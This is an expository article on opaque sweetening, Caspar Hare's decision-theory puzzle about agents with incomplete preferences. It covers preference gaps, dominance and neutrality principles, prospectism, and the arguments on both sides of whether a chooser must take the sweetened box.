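# Opaque sweetening: choosing under uncertainty with incomplete preferences

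## Preference gaps and why a small bonus does not close them

Opaque sweetening is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. The puzzle concerns agents with incomplete preferences, which can prefer neither of two options without regarding them as equally good. In *Take the sugar*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) asked what such an agent should do when the two options are in closed boxes, it doesn't know which box holds which option, and one box comes with a little extra money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the debate that followed as ongoing, with little consensus.

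Suppose a woman wins a competition and can choose either a week's skiing in the Alps or a week at the beach as her prize (the two holidays come from Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder*). She may prefer one of them, or she may rank them exactly level, in which case she is indifferent. But she may also see good reasons for each holiday and find that neither set of reasons outweighs the other, yet the two are not exactly balanced. She then has a *preference gap*, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Preferences are incomplete if they contain at least one gap, and complete otherwise.

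In everyday speech, a person with a preference gap may well say that she is "indifferent", even though she has reached no verdict on how the options compare. Indifference in the technical sense is the verdict that they tie. Bales, Cohen and Handfield mostly avoid the word for this reason in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*.

Preference gaps tend to appear when a person cares about several things and has no fixed rate of exchange between them. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better and poetry would be more fulfilling, but this person has no precise way of trading pay against fulfilment. Gaps can also appear in much smaller choices. Raskoff, in *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences*, gives the example of a diner who values both health and taste and has to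 pick between oatmeal and pancakes. Often the diner has no settled trade-off between the two values, though the usual model of rational choice assumes one.

### The small-improvement test

In both a tie and a gap, the prize-winner prefers neither holiday, but the two differ in how she responds to a small bonus. In the argument below, A is the ski week, B is the beach week, and A+ is the ski week with a dollar added.

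1. Suppose that A and B are exactly equal in her eyes.
2. She prefers A+ to A, because she would rather have the dollar than not.
3. Whatever she prefers to one of two exact equals she must also prefer to the other. So she must prefer A+ to B.
4. She does not prefer A+ to B. A dollar leaves her as torn as before.
5. So A and B are not exactly equal. Since she prefers neither, there is a gap between them.

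Step 3 is hard to dispute because it follows from what "equal" means. Bales and colleagues define two things as equal in value when neither is better and anything better or worse than one is also better or worse than the other. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 4, which is a claim about how people respond. Bales and colleagues support it with a case in which your mother is in the path of a flood, your father is in the path of an avalanche, and you can save only one of them. The government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not to relatives of avalanche victims, so saving your father comes with a small bonus. If the two rescues were exactly equal, the counselling would break the tie, but hardly anyone would treat it that way. Bales and colleagues find the same pattern in a choice between bowling and a picnic when the tram fare to the picnic goes up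 by ten cents.

Hare calls such gaps "insensitive to mild sweetening", where a *sweetening* is a small improvement to an option. A large enough improvement will still close the gap. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023), a collector called Mira can't decide whether to trade two of her marbles for four matchsticks, and she still can't decide when the offer rises to five. But she will happily give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles.

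A form of this argument appears in Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), which proposes the bonus as a test of indifference. If a person is indifferent between two acts, adding an arbitrarily small bonus to either should make them prefer it. Savage was not wholly satisfied with the test, because whoever applies it must already know what counts as a small bonus. He also wanted to infer preferences from decisions rather than introspection, which raises a fair worry about step 4, since that step seems to rest on how torn a person feels. There are behavioural alternatives, however. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) mentions a proposal to count two options as incomparable for a person who will pay a small price to put off choosing between them. Someone who is indifferent between the options has no obvious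 reason to pay for the delay.

If the prize-winner knows what each choice will bring, a preference gap need not leave her without guidance. She can follow the rule that the economist Amartya Sen called maximization, which permits any option that is not worse than another one on offer, so she may choose either holiday. (Over a long series of trades this rule can lose her money, a problem that comes up again for agents who face many offers.) Gaps are harder to handle under uncertainty, because the standard theory of choice under uncertainty requires complete preferences, which she lacks.

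### Expected utility without a utility function

That theory is expected utility. It gives every outcome a number, its *utility*, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. To evaluate a risky option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility = (probability of outcome 1 × its utility) + (probability of outcome 2 × its utility) + …

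The agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose someone has complete preferences, with utilities of 10 for the ski week, 6 for the beach week and 0 for staying at home. A coin flip that yields the ski week on heads and staying at home on tails has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A certain beach week has a utility of 6, so this person should choose the beach. If the beach week's utility were only 4, the coin flip would be the better choice, so the advice depends on how far the beach week falls below the ski week.

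For the prize-winner no such numbers exist, as three lines are enough to show. Write u for her supposed utility function.

- She prefers neither A nor B, so neither number can be larger than the other: u(A) = u(B).
- She prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) > u(A).
- It follows that u(A+) > u(B), and so that she prefers A+ to B, which she does not.

For any two real numbers, either they are equal or one is larger, so a utility function, which assigns a number to each option, cannot represent a preference gap. Someone with a preference gap therefore has no utilities to multiply by the probabilities, so she cannot use expected utility theory to choose.

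One response is to use many utility functions instead of one. A *coherent completion* of her preferences is a complete ranking, with a utility function, that keeps all her preferences and fills the gaps consistently. One completion might put the ski week at 10 and the beach week at 6, another might reverse these numbers, and a third might put both at 8. If a dollar adds 0.1 on each, all three rank A+ above A, as she does. But the first and third rank A+ above B, while the second ranks B above A+. This difference represents her preference gap. No single completion describes her, because each includes judgments she has not made.

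In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, every preference relation over lotteries that satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility other than completeness can be represented by a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. But the theorem takes her preferences over lotteries as given. Someone who knows only her preferences over the holidays themselves, and wants to know what they commit her to when she chooses between lotteries, still needs an argument for those axioms.

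### States, prospects and dominance

Some choices between gambles are easy even for an agent with preference gaps. Suppose the organisers will flip a fair coin to decide which holiday the prize-winner gets, and they offer her a choice of two tickets.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket with a dollar | A+ | B+ |
| Ordinary ticket | A | B |

Each column is a *state*, a way the world might be that determines what each choice yields. Each cell holds an *outcome*, what she gets if she makes that choice in that state. An option's *prospect* is the list of its possible outcomes with their probabilities, leaving out which state yields which outcome. The ordinary ticket's prospect is a one-in-two chance of A and a one-in-two chance of B. Two options can have the same prospect but different outcomes in every state, such as a bet that pays ten dollars if a fair coin lands heads and a bet that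 pays ten dollars if it lands tails.

She should clearly take the ticket with a dollar. If the coin lands heads she prefers A+ to A, and if it lands tails she prefers B+ to B. One option *strictly dominates* another when the agent prefers its outcome in every state, and *weakly dominates* it when its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Decision theorists of nearly every school accept that an agent should not choose a dominated option, as long as the choice does not affect how probable the states are. Bales and colleagues illustrate this condition with a fatalist who hears an air-raid siren. He reasons that he will either die in the raid or survive it, and that in both cases he would rather not sit in an uncomfortable shelter. His mistake is to ignore that sheltering changes his chance of dying.

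Dominance works for the prize-winner because it compares outcomes within a column, so she never has to weigh skiing against the beach. The principle no longer applies once a column contains a gap. Suppose one ticket yields A+ however the coin lands, while another yields A on heads and B on tails. She prefers A+ to A, but she has no preference between A+ and B and is not indifferent between them either, so neither form of dominance holds. Many people still feel that she ought to take the first ticket. If they are right, some principle beyond ordinary dominance must explain why.

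### What a gap might be

Philosophers disagree about what lies behind a preference gap. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that the values at stake can be *incommensurable*, so that neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a clarinettist is better, and the two are not equally good. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, distinguishes incomparability from *parity*, which she considers a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equal. Her best-known example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative, and their fields are too different for them to count as equally creative. But Mozart can clearly be compared with a bad sculptor, and a series of small improvements leads from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement should destroy comparability, so she concludes that Mozart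 and Michelangelo are comparable.

John Broome and others think that apparent incommensurability is only vagueness. "At least as good as" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does, so in a hard choice it may be indeterminate which option is better. A simpler possibility is that the person's ranking is unfinished. Raskoff stresses that people sometimes close a gap themselves by deciding how much each value counts or who they want to become, and until they do, they have no ranking of those options.

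The puzzle of opaque sweetening arises on each of these readings, because it requires only that the chooser prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, and have no preference between either version of one holiday and either version of the other. Doody treats the gap as a fact about the chooser's psychology, which may or may not match some relation among the values themselves, and Bales and colleagues set aside the difference between parity and incomparability. The case would be different if the prize-winner had a complete ranking but did not know what it was. She could then arguably treat the ranking as one more thing she is uncertain about and weigh the possibilities by their probability. Lederman doubts that this fits every case, because some people sometimes seem to have no deeper preference that further reflection or analysis would reveal.

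### Completeness as a demand of rationality

Many decision theorists would reply that the prize-winner is irrational. On the orthodox view, rational preferences are complete, and a person who finds a gap in her own has more thinking to do. The prize-winner's preferences violate Savage's first postulate, which requires that if a person does not prefer one act to a second, and does not prefer the second to a third, then she does not prefer the first to the third. The prize-winner does not prefer A+ to B, and she does not prefer B to A. She therefore should not prefer A+ to A, but she does. Savage meant his postulates mainly as norms, a way to "police my own decisions for consistency", much as a person uses logic to check beliefs.

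The founders of the theory were less committed to this requirement than its later standing suggests. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in a passage that Cailloux and Destercke quote, accept only "for the moment" that an individual's preferences are complete. Savage was somewhat tempted to allow incomparable acts, which would do justice to the experience of indecision. He guessed that the idea would prove "a blind alley", but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could show whether it was. Eight years after Savage's book, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume that every two alternatives are comparable. Doody thinks decision theorists have often assumed completeness for mathematical convenience, without defending it as a requirement of reason.

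Experiments bear on the question only indirectly. Cailloux and Destercke report a study of two imaginary programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between them, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people had to name the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that choice in only 12% of cases. Preferences that shift with the form of the question are not the stable ranking described in textbooks, but the result does not show a gap, because a person could have a complete ranking at every moment and a different one a minute later. The study also concerns how people actually choose, so it does not directly test the orthodox claim, which is about how they should choose.

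Bales and colleagues argue that rationality cannot demand complete preferences if it can demand only what an agent is able to do. They note that actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, and that a finite mind cannot rank them all and keep the ranking consistent. They do not expect this to persuade a committed defender of the orthodox view, who could answer that completeness is an ideal to approach, or that it need only hold among the few options available. Francis and Gustafsson leave the matter open, calling it "far from clear" that rationality permits incomplete preferences. They point out that if it does not, opaque sweetening does not threaten the principles that seem to conflict in it.

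## Two closed boxes and a dollar: Caspar Hare's puzzle

In Hare's original case, which Bales and colleagues quote, the chooser has a preference gap between two prizes, A and B. Someone tosses a coin to decide which prize goes in which of two opaque boxes, without letting the chooser see which goes where. A second toss decides which box also gets a dollar, and she sees the dollar go into the right-hand box. She may then take one of the boxes.

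The second toss decides which box gets the dollar, so the chooser learns nothing about which prize is in which box from seeing it, and she gives each arrangement a probability of one half. If the person filling the boxes placed the dollar instead, its position could be a hint, because that person knows what is in each box and might have some reason to put the money with one prize rather than the other.

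Hare leaves A and B open. In the version by Doody they are vouchers for the ski week and the beach week, and the bonus is twenty dollars. Suppose the chooser is the prize-winner, the bonus is one dollar, and "heads" stands for the arrangement with the ski week in the box that has the dollar. Her choice is then between a *sweetened box* and a *plain box*:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | A+ | B+ |
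| Plain box | B | A |

The top row matches the ticket with a dollar from the earlier lottery, where dominance settled the choice. The row for the plain box has the ordinary ticket's two holidays swapped. In each column, the boxes now hold different holidays, and the prize-winner has a gap between the two outcomes.

The case does not require a full account of how she compares the four prizes. Rabinowicz (2021), in *Incommensurability Meets Risk*, starts from four facts: A+ is better than A, B+ is better than B, A+ is not better than B, and B+ is not better than A. The gaps follow by transitivity, the rule that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. For instance, if B were better than A+, then B+ would be better than B, B better than A+, and A+ better than A, so B+ would be better than A, which contradicts the fourth fact. Similar reasoning rules out a tie between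 A+ and B, and shows that there is a gap between each version of the ski week and each version of the beach week.

The bonus has to be small. Ten thousand dollars would presumably make the sweetened box preferable in both columns, so it would strictly dominate the plain one and there would be no puzzle.

With a dollar added to one box, one verdict is that she must take the sweetened box, because it gives her the same even chance of each holiday as the plain box, plus a dollar. The opposing verdict is that she may take either, because she knows that however the coin landed, she does not prefer the sweetened box's contents to the plain box's. Hare describes the problem as a fork in the road for decision theorists and presents two ways of extending the standard theory, one for each verdict.

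### The same choice with sums of money

Nothing puzzling happens if the prizes are all sums of money. Francis and Gustafsson open their paper with such a case:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | $4 | $2 |
| No sugar | $1 | $3 |

This has the structure of Hare's table, where A is three dollars, B is one dollar and the sweetening is one dollar. "Sugar" gives an even chance of four dollars or two, and "no sugar" gives an even chance of three dollars or one. Anyone who likes money must choose "sugar", even though it leaves her a dollar worse off if the coin lands tails.

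Expected utility theory agrees, and it does not matter how cautious she is about risk. The two options compare as follows:

sugar: ½ × u($4) + ½ × u($2)

no sugar: ½ × u($3) + ½ × u($1)

Four dollars have more utility than three, and two have more than one, so the first sum is larger. The same calculation works for holidays or any other prizes, as long as the chooser has complete preferences and therefore a utility function. If u(A+) is greater than u(A) and u(B+) is greater than u(B), the sweetened box has the higher expected utility.

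Moreover, a chooser with complete preferences can never regard the plain box as at least as good in both states. That would require u(B) ≥ u(A+) on heads and u(A) ≥ u(B+) on tails. Putting these together with her preference for the sweetened version of each prize gives:

u(B) ≥ u(A+) > u(A) ≥ u(B+) > u(B)

B would have to have more utility than itself. So for her the sweetened box always does better in at least one state, and its better chances reflect that. The dollar also gives the prize-winner a better set of chances, but there is no state in which she prefers what the sweetened box yields, a combination that is possible only with a preference gap.

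### Four principles that cannot all be true

Doody turns the conflict between the two verdicts into a proof that four principles are inconsistent if preference gaps are rational.

- *Neutrality*: if every outcome is exactly as likely on one option as on another, the agent must be indifferent between the two options.
- *Strict Dominance*: if one option strictly dominates another, the agent must prefer it.
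- *Sensitivity to Sweetening*: if the agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, she must prefer X to Z.
- *Never Worse Principle*: an option is permissible if there is no state in which the agent disprefers its outcome to the outcome of an alternative. Doody states this in terms of preference: rationality does not then require her to prefer the alternative.

The third principle applies only to options that tie, and it is the same rule as step 3 of the small-improvement test. Its name can mislead because it suggests that a small bonus also closes gaps.

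One objection to Neutrality is that a ski week after heads might be a different outcome from a ski week after tails, in which case the boxes never offer the same outcomes. Doody answers that decision theorists describe outcomes finely enough to include everything the chooser cares about. The table has "A" in both columns on the assumption that the prize-winner doesn't care how the coin lands, and it would be wrong if she did.

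The proof adds a middle row to the table, for the sweetened box with its dollar taken out.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | A+ | B+ |
| Same box without the dollar | A | B |
| Plain box | B | A |

1. The middle and bottom rows each give a one-in-two chance of A and a one-in-two chance of B. By Neutrality, she must be indifferent between them.
2. The top row beats the middle row in both columns, since she prefers A+ to A and B+ to B. By Strict Dominance, she must prefer the sweetened box to the same box without the dollar.
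3. She therefore prefers the top row to the middle row, and is indifferent between the middle row and the bottom row. By Sensitivity to Sweetening, she must prefer the sweetened box to the plain box.
4. On heads she does not prefer A+ to B, and on tails she does not prefer B+ to A. By the Never Worse Principle, rationality does not require her to prefer the sweetened box to the plain box.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. Only step 4 depends on the gap between the holidays. Steps 1 to 3 hold for any chooser who prefers the sweetened version of each prize, so they agree with expected utility theory when the prizes are sums of money.

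The proof holds even though nobody offers the prize-winner the box in the middle row, because the principles concern how she should rank options, not only which available option she should pick. It matters more that the coin is fair. If heads were more likely than tails, the middle row would give a better chance of skiing than the bottom row, and Neutrality would no longer apply. But changing the coin does not make the four principles consistent, because one case is enough to prove an inconsistency.

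### The price of giving up each principle

An orthodox decision theorist can keep all four by insisting that rational preferences have no gaps, but anyone who allows gaps has to drop at least one.

Without Strict Dominance, the prize-winner would not have to prefer a box with a dollar in it to the same box without the dollar, even though she knows that the first contains something she prefers, whichever holiday is inside. Neither side in the debate rejects Strict Dominance.

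Dropping Sensitivity to Sweetening is not much more attractive. She would be indifferent between the plain box and the other box without its dollar. She would prefer the other box with the dollar to the same box without it, but would still not prefer it to the plain one. Doody treats the principle as part of what "indifferent" means, and by the small-improvement test there would seem to be another gap between the two boxes. Neutrality rules out such a gap, so this response tends to turn into a rejection of Neutrality.

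Rejecting Neutrality outright means holding that it can matter which state yields which outcome, even when the states are equally likely and the chooser doesn't care about the states themselves. The prize-winner would have a gap between two boxes that each offer an even chance of the same two holidays. Doody explains why a defender of the Never Worse Principle should welcome this. On that view, an agent's attitude to two options should match the relation between their actual outcomes whenever she is in a position to know it. The prize-winner knows that one box holds the ski week and the other the beach week, so she knows that the relation is a gap. If the bottom row of the table read A and then B, as the middle row does, she would know instead that both options lead to the same holiday. Moving outcomes between states therefore changes what she can know without changing the chances.

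Weakening Neutrality does not block the three-row argument. Rabinowicz runs a version that replaces Neutrality with a weaker principle called Switch, which holds that two actions are equally good if one results from the other just by swapping outcomes between two equally probable states. The middle and bottom rows differ by one such swap, so anyone who denies that the sweetened box is better must also deny Switch. Rabinowicz acknowledges that opponents will do so.

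The remaining possibility is to drop the Never Worse Principle. Rationality could then require the prize-winner to prefer the sweetened box, even though she is certain that she does not prefer its contents to those of the plain box. She could still accept ordinary dominance reasoning, on which rationality never requires her to prefer an alternative to an option whose outcome is at least as good in every state. This weaker principle does not cover the plain box, because when there is a gap between two prizes, neither is at least as good as the other. Where there are no gaps, "not worse" and "at least as good" are equivalent, so the two principles coincide. Rabinowicz makes this point about a closely related principle concerning which actions are better.

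It is also odd to use the Never Worse Principle to defend the plain box in particular. Neither box is ever worse than the other, so any support this gives the plain box also goes to the sweetened one. A defender of the principle can reply that it is only meant to show what is permissible, and that the symmetry suggests taking either box is permissible.

Doody thinks the inconsistency is of limited interest, because the best case for Neutrality is also a case against the Never Worse Principle, and vice versa. People who think that only outcomes and their probabilities matter have no reason to find the Never Worse Principle compelling when preferences have gaps, while people who think that known relations between actual outcomes matter have no reason to accept Neutrality. This seems to explain why the proof alone has not moved either side. The proof does show that no compromise can keep all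 four principles, and Doody goes on to derive a second inconsistency from principles meant to be harder for either side to reject.

### Who takes which side

Before Hare described the case, several theories implied that the prize-winner must take the sweetened box, though their defenders did not always argue for the underlying idea. Doody's examples include work by I. J. Good from 1952 and later proposals by Isaac Levi, Amartya Sen, Paul Weirich and several economists, including Dubra and colleagues. Roughly, these theories all represent the agent by a set of utility functions, each of which gives some weight to the dollar and so ranks the sweetened box higher.

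Hare cautiously takes the same side. According to Bales and colleagues, he finds strong considerations for both verdicts but leans towards the theory he calls *prospectism*, on which an option is permissible exactly when it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent completion of the agent's preferences. Ralf Bader is less hesitant, arguing in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that an agent should compare gambles by their chances of reaching each level of outcome, even when some outcomes are not comparable with others. Rabinowicz also favours the sweetened option, but treats the puzzle as one about value, asking whether one action is better than the other. His example is a choice between trips to the Galápagos Islands and Peru, with a small discount as the bonus. Francis and Gustafsson hold that the chooser must prefer the sweetened box if preference gaps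 are rational at all.

On the other side, Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues that one may take either option, using a different case. A donor can give a large sum either to a meal programme for homeless people or to an arts programme in a low-income school, and the two gifts would be on a par. The donor has to deliver the money in cash to the chosen programme's office. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor cannot remember which is which and cannot find out. While getting into the car, the donor sees a man heading east on a hot day with what looks like a heavy suitcase, and could give him a lift by driving east.

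The lift has the same role as the dollar. Schoenfield accepts that many people feel the donor should go east, but notes that intuitions differ. She argues that the donor may go either way, because expected value matters only as a guide to actual value, and the donor knows that neither direction will lead to a better outcome than the other.

Bales and colleagues reach the same verdict through their Competitiveness principle, which permits any action whose consequences are, in every state, no worse than those of the alternatives. For the two boxes, it amounts to the Never Worse Principle. Neither they nor Schoenfield offers a complete decision theory. Both defend a condition that such a theory has to meet, and the only existing theory that Schoenfield knew to meet hers was one that Hare had worked out for the permissive verdict and then set aside. Their opponents have the advantage of a rule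 that also covers other choices, but that does not make the condition itself less plausible.

Doody criticises both camps. Doody describes a choice in which prospectism requires the prize-winner to pay a small fee for the sweetened box, although a free roll of a die would never give her a worse outcome and would probably give her a better one. Against the permissive side, Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory which keeps the Never Worse Principle will violate transitivity, so an agent may prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. Such preferences can expose the agent to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable to her but together leave her with a certain loss.

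## One closed box and a dollar: judging options by their chances alone

One of Hare's arguments for taking the sweetened box starts from an easier case. A coin toss decides whether the ski week or the beach week goes into a single closed box, and the prize-winner does not see which. She can take the box with or without an added dollar.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Box and dollar | A+ | B+ |
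| Box alone | A | B |

As with the two lottery tickets, the option with the dollar strictly dominates the other, so she must take it.

The two-box case differs only in the bottom row, where A and B change places. Bales and colleagues lay out the argument roughly as follows.

1. In the one-box case, rationality requires her to take the dollar.
2. The options in the two-box case have the same prospects as the options in the one-box case.
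3. What she may rationally do depends only on the prospects of her options.
4. So in the two-box case, rationality requires her to take the sweetened box.

The first two steps are secure. Hare calls the third *Prospects Determine Permissibility*. Its appeal comes from expected utility theory, whose calculations don't use information about which state yields which outcome. Hare wants to keep this feature for choosers without a single utility function.

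Bales and colleagues reject the third step. They think taking the dollar is compulsory in the one-box case because of dominance, which does not apply to the two boxes. They concede that some rational people might treat the two choices alike, but find it implausible that rationality requires it. Their explanation of step 1 therefore does not carry over to step 4, so step 3 needs separate support.

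### Prospectism as a procedure

Prospectism builds the third step into a rule for any choice under uncertainty. The chooser, or a theorist on her behalf, proceeds in three stages:

1. List the coherent completions of her preferences.
2. On each completion, work out the expected utility of every available option.
3. Permit an option if it comes first, or ties for first, on at least one completion.

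The rule also works when there is no uncertainty. Suppose she can choose between A, A+ and B, knowing which is which. Some completions put A+ first and others put B first, so she may take either. No completion puts A first, because every completion keeps her preference for A+ over A. So she may not take the ski week without the dollar when she could have it with the dollar, which is surely right.

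A completion has to include a utility function as well as an order, because expected utility depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Two completions can both rank the ski week above the beach week, one by a little and the other by a lot. There are therefore infinitely many completions, but three are enough to show the pattern. Suppose again that the dollar adds 0.1 to the utility of either holiday.

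| Utility of ski week and beach week | Sweetened box | Plain box |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | ½ × 10.1 + ½ × 6.1 = 8.1 | ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8 |
| 6 and 10 | ½ × 6.1 + ½ × 10.1 = 8.1 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 |
| 8 and 8 | ½ × 8.1 + ½ × 8.1 = 8.1 | ½ × 8 + ½ × 8 = 8 |

The sweetened box wins by 0.1 each time. Doody proves the general result in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* by taking an arbitrary completion, with utility function u, and subtracting the plain box's expected utility from the sweetened box's:

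½ × [u(A+) − u(A)] + ½ × [u(B+) − u(B)]

Both brackets are positive on every completion, because she prefers each holiday with the dollar to the same holiday without it. The plain box is therefore never best, and under prospectism she may not take it. How a completion ranks skiing against the beach doesn't affect the comparison between the boxes, because each holiday is as likely in one box as in the other.

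### Uneven odds

The comparison between the holidays returns as soon as the coin is biased. Let p be the probability of heads, which is the arrangement with the ski week in the sweetened box, and let s be the utility that the bonus adds to either holiday. On any completion, the expected utilities are:

sweetened box: p × (u(A) + s) + (1 − p) × (u(B) + s)

plain box: p × u(B) + (1 − p) × u(A)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the sweetened box's advantage:

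(2p − 1) × (u(A) − u(B)) + s

When p is one half, the first term is zero and only the bonus is left. When heads is more likely than tails, the plain box is more likely to contain the beach week, so refusing the bonus is permissible if, on some completion, the beach week's value exceeds the ski week's by at least s ÷ (2p − 1).

| Probability of heads | Lead that the beach week needs, in multiples of the bonus |
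|---|---|
| 50% | No lead is enough |
| 51% | 50 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 100% | 1 |

The same figures hold for the ski week when tails is the more likely result.

The wider her gap, the larger the lead the completions allow. Suppose she would need about a thousand dollars on top of the ski week to prefer it to the beach week, and each of those dollars is worth as much to her as the first. Then on some completion the beach week leads by nearly a thousand times the bonus, and she may refuse the dollar once the probability of heads reaches roughly 50.05%. For someone with a wide gap, prospectism requires taking the bonus only when the odds are almost exactly even.

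Bales and colleagues think this sensitivity to the odds counts against the view. They replace the coin with a die. In the one-box case, the box holds the ski week if the die lands on six and the beach week otherwise. She must still take the dollar, because dominance doesn't depend on the probabilities. In the matching two-box case, the sweetened box holds the ski week if the die lands on six and the beach week otherwise, so the plain box has a five-in-six chance of containing the ski week. Here prospectism doesn't require her to take the bonus. On the completion with utilities of 10 for skiing and 6 for the beach, the plain box's expected utility is about 9.3 and the sweetened box's about 6.8. With the utilities reversed, the sweetened box's expected utility is higher by about as much, so she may take either box.

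They object that the die doesn't affect the intuition about one box, yet greatly affects the verdict of the theory that this intuition is supposed to support. A prospectist can fairly reply that the argument from one box to two relied on identical prospects. The die makes the prospects differ, so the theory no longer gives that verdict exactly when the argument stops applying. She also now has a reason in favor of the plain box, since it gives her a much better chance of skiing. But this reply doesn't settle the original dispute, because it doesn't show that the chances, rather than dominance, explain why she must take the dollar in the one-box case.

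Bales and colleagues also consider a rule that ignores probabilities. It prohibits an option if at least one of its possible outcomes is worse than some possible outcome of an alternative, and none is better than any of that alternative's. This rule prohibits the plain box and so requires the bonus, whatever the odds. But they reject it because it sometimes prohibits every available option.

### More than two options

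Prospectism permits an option that is best on some completion. A more lenient rule would permit any option that no single rival beats on every completion. The rules can disagree when there are three options, but they agree when there are only two boxes, because if one box is never best, the other must beat it on every completion.

Suppose the organisers offer the prize-winner the ski week, the beach week, or a fair coin flip between the two. The flip comes with a small fee, which reduces utility by 0.1.

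| | Ski 10, beach 6 | Ski 6, beach 10 | Ski 8, beach 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski week | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Beach week | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Soured flip | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The flip never comes first, because its expected utility is the average of the two holidays' utilities minus the fee, and an average cannot exceed the larger of two numbers. Prospectism therefore forbids it. The lenient rule permits it, because the flip beats the ski week in the second column and the beach week in the first, so neither holiday beats it on every completion.

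There are reasons for both verdicts. However the prize-winner might come to rank the holidays, she would do better to pick one directly than to pay for a coin flip to decide. But until she ranks them, she does not prefer any holiday to the flip, and a critic who calls the flip a mistake cannot say which holiday she should have taken instead. Prospectism treats the first reason as decisive. This view is stronger than the two-box case requires, since someone could agree with Hare about the boxes and still allow the flip.

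Doody gives a similar example, with a structure that the philosopher Isaac Levi had discussed. A diner who cares about taste and health can have apple pie, blueberries or a cantaloupe cake. The pie is the tastiest and the least healthy, and the blueberries are the reverse. The cake is only slightly tastier than the blueberries and only slightly healthier than the pie. No way of weighing taste against health puts the cake first, although some weightings put it above the pie and others put it above the blueberries. But the diner has a gap between every two desserts, so a completion that only has to fill the gaps consistently could put the cake on top. Excluding the cake therefore takes a restriction that the soured flip does not need, which is to count only the completions that come from some weighting of taste and health.

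### Related rules and the multi-utility theorem

The earlier theories that favour the sweetened box vary in how closely they resemble Hare's rule. Bales and colleagues call Paul Weirich's theory extremely similar and trace the idea through him to the statistician I. J. Good, whose version Doody calls quantizationism. Levi's rule of V-admissibility likewise depends on whether an option is best on some acceptable way of valuing the outcomes. Amartya Sen's intersection maximization is closer to the lenient rule, since it relies on the comparisons that all the rankings share. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) later proposed a refinement of Hare's rule based on the rankings from the whole set of coherent completions.

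Economists usually reach a set of utility functions from the other direction, starting with preferences over lotteries. The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok belongs to this approach. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, give the version for a finite set of prizes and credit it to Shapley and Baucells as well. Write L(x) for the probability that lottery L gives to prize x. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries L and M:

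L is at least as good as M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x) for every u in U

The sums run over all the prizes, so each side is an expected utility. The first axiom, reflexivity, requires every lottery to be at least as good as itself, and the second is transitivity. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change how they compare. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities change gradually. Conversely, any such set of functions generates preferences that satisfy the axioms. If the preferences are also complete, a single function is enough.

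An agent who satisfies these axioms must prefer the sweetened box. This follows from independence and transitivity alone. She prefers A+ to A, so by independence she must prefer an even chance of A+ or B to an even chance of A or B. She also prefers B+ to B, so by independence she must prefer an even chance of A+ or B+ to an even chance of A+ or B. By transitivity, she must prefer the sweetened box's lottery to the plain box's.

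This does not settle the puzzle, because the theorem defines a lottery as a list of prizes with their probabilities. The plain box and the other box without its dollar therefore count as the same lottery, and anyone who rejects Neutrality will object to that description before considering the axioms. The theorem also implies less than prospectism does about choices among several options. It concerns when an agent prefers one lottery to another, and so gives no reason against choosing the soured flip, since she prefers neither holiday to it.

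### A reason for one box and none for the other

Hare's other argument, which does not rely on the one-box case, appeals to the prize-winner's reasons. She will get a dollar only if she takes the sweetened box, which is a reason to take it rather than the plain one. She knows of nothing that favours the plain box over the sweetened one. Hare argues that it is irrational to do something for which one has no reason when one has a reason to do something else.

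Doody illustrates this by imagining that someone later asks the chooser to explain her choice. If she took the sweetened box, she can mention the dollar. If she took the plain box, she might say that she had a chance of winning the ski week, but the other box offered the same chance. If the plain box held the beach week, everything good about the beach was a reason to take it, but not a reason she had, since she did not know where the beach week was.

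Bales and colleagues accept the principle about reasons but question whether the dollar is the right kind of reason. On one reading of what it means for a fact to count in favour of an option, she must prefer any situation with the dollar to any situation without it. She does not have that preference, since she does not prefer the ski week with a dollar to the beach week. On another reading, she need only prefer getting the dollar when everything else is equal. She does, but she knows that everything else is not equal, because taking the dollar means giving up a different and very valuable holiday. They conclude that this weaker preference cannot show what she ought to do.

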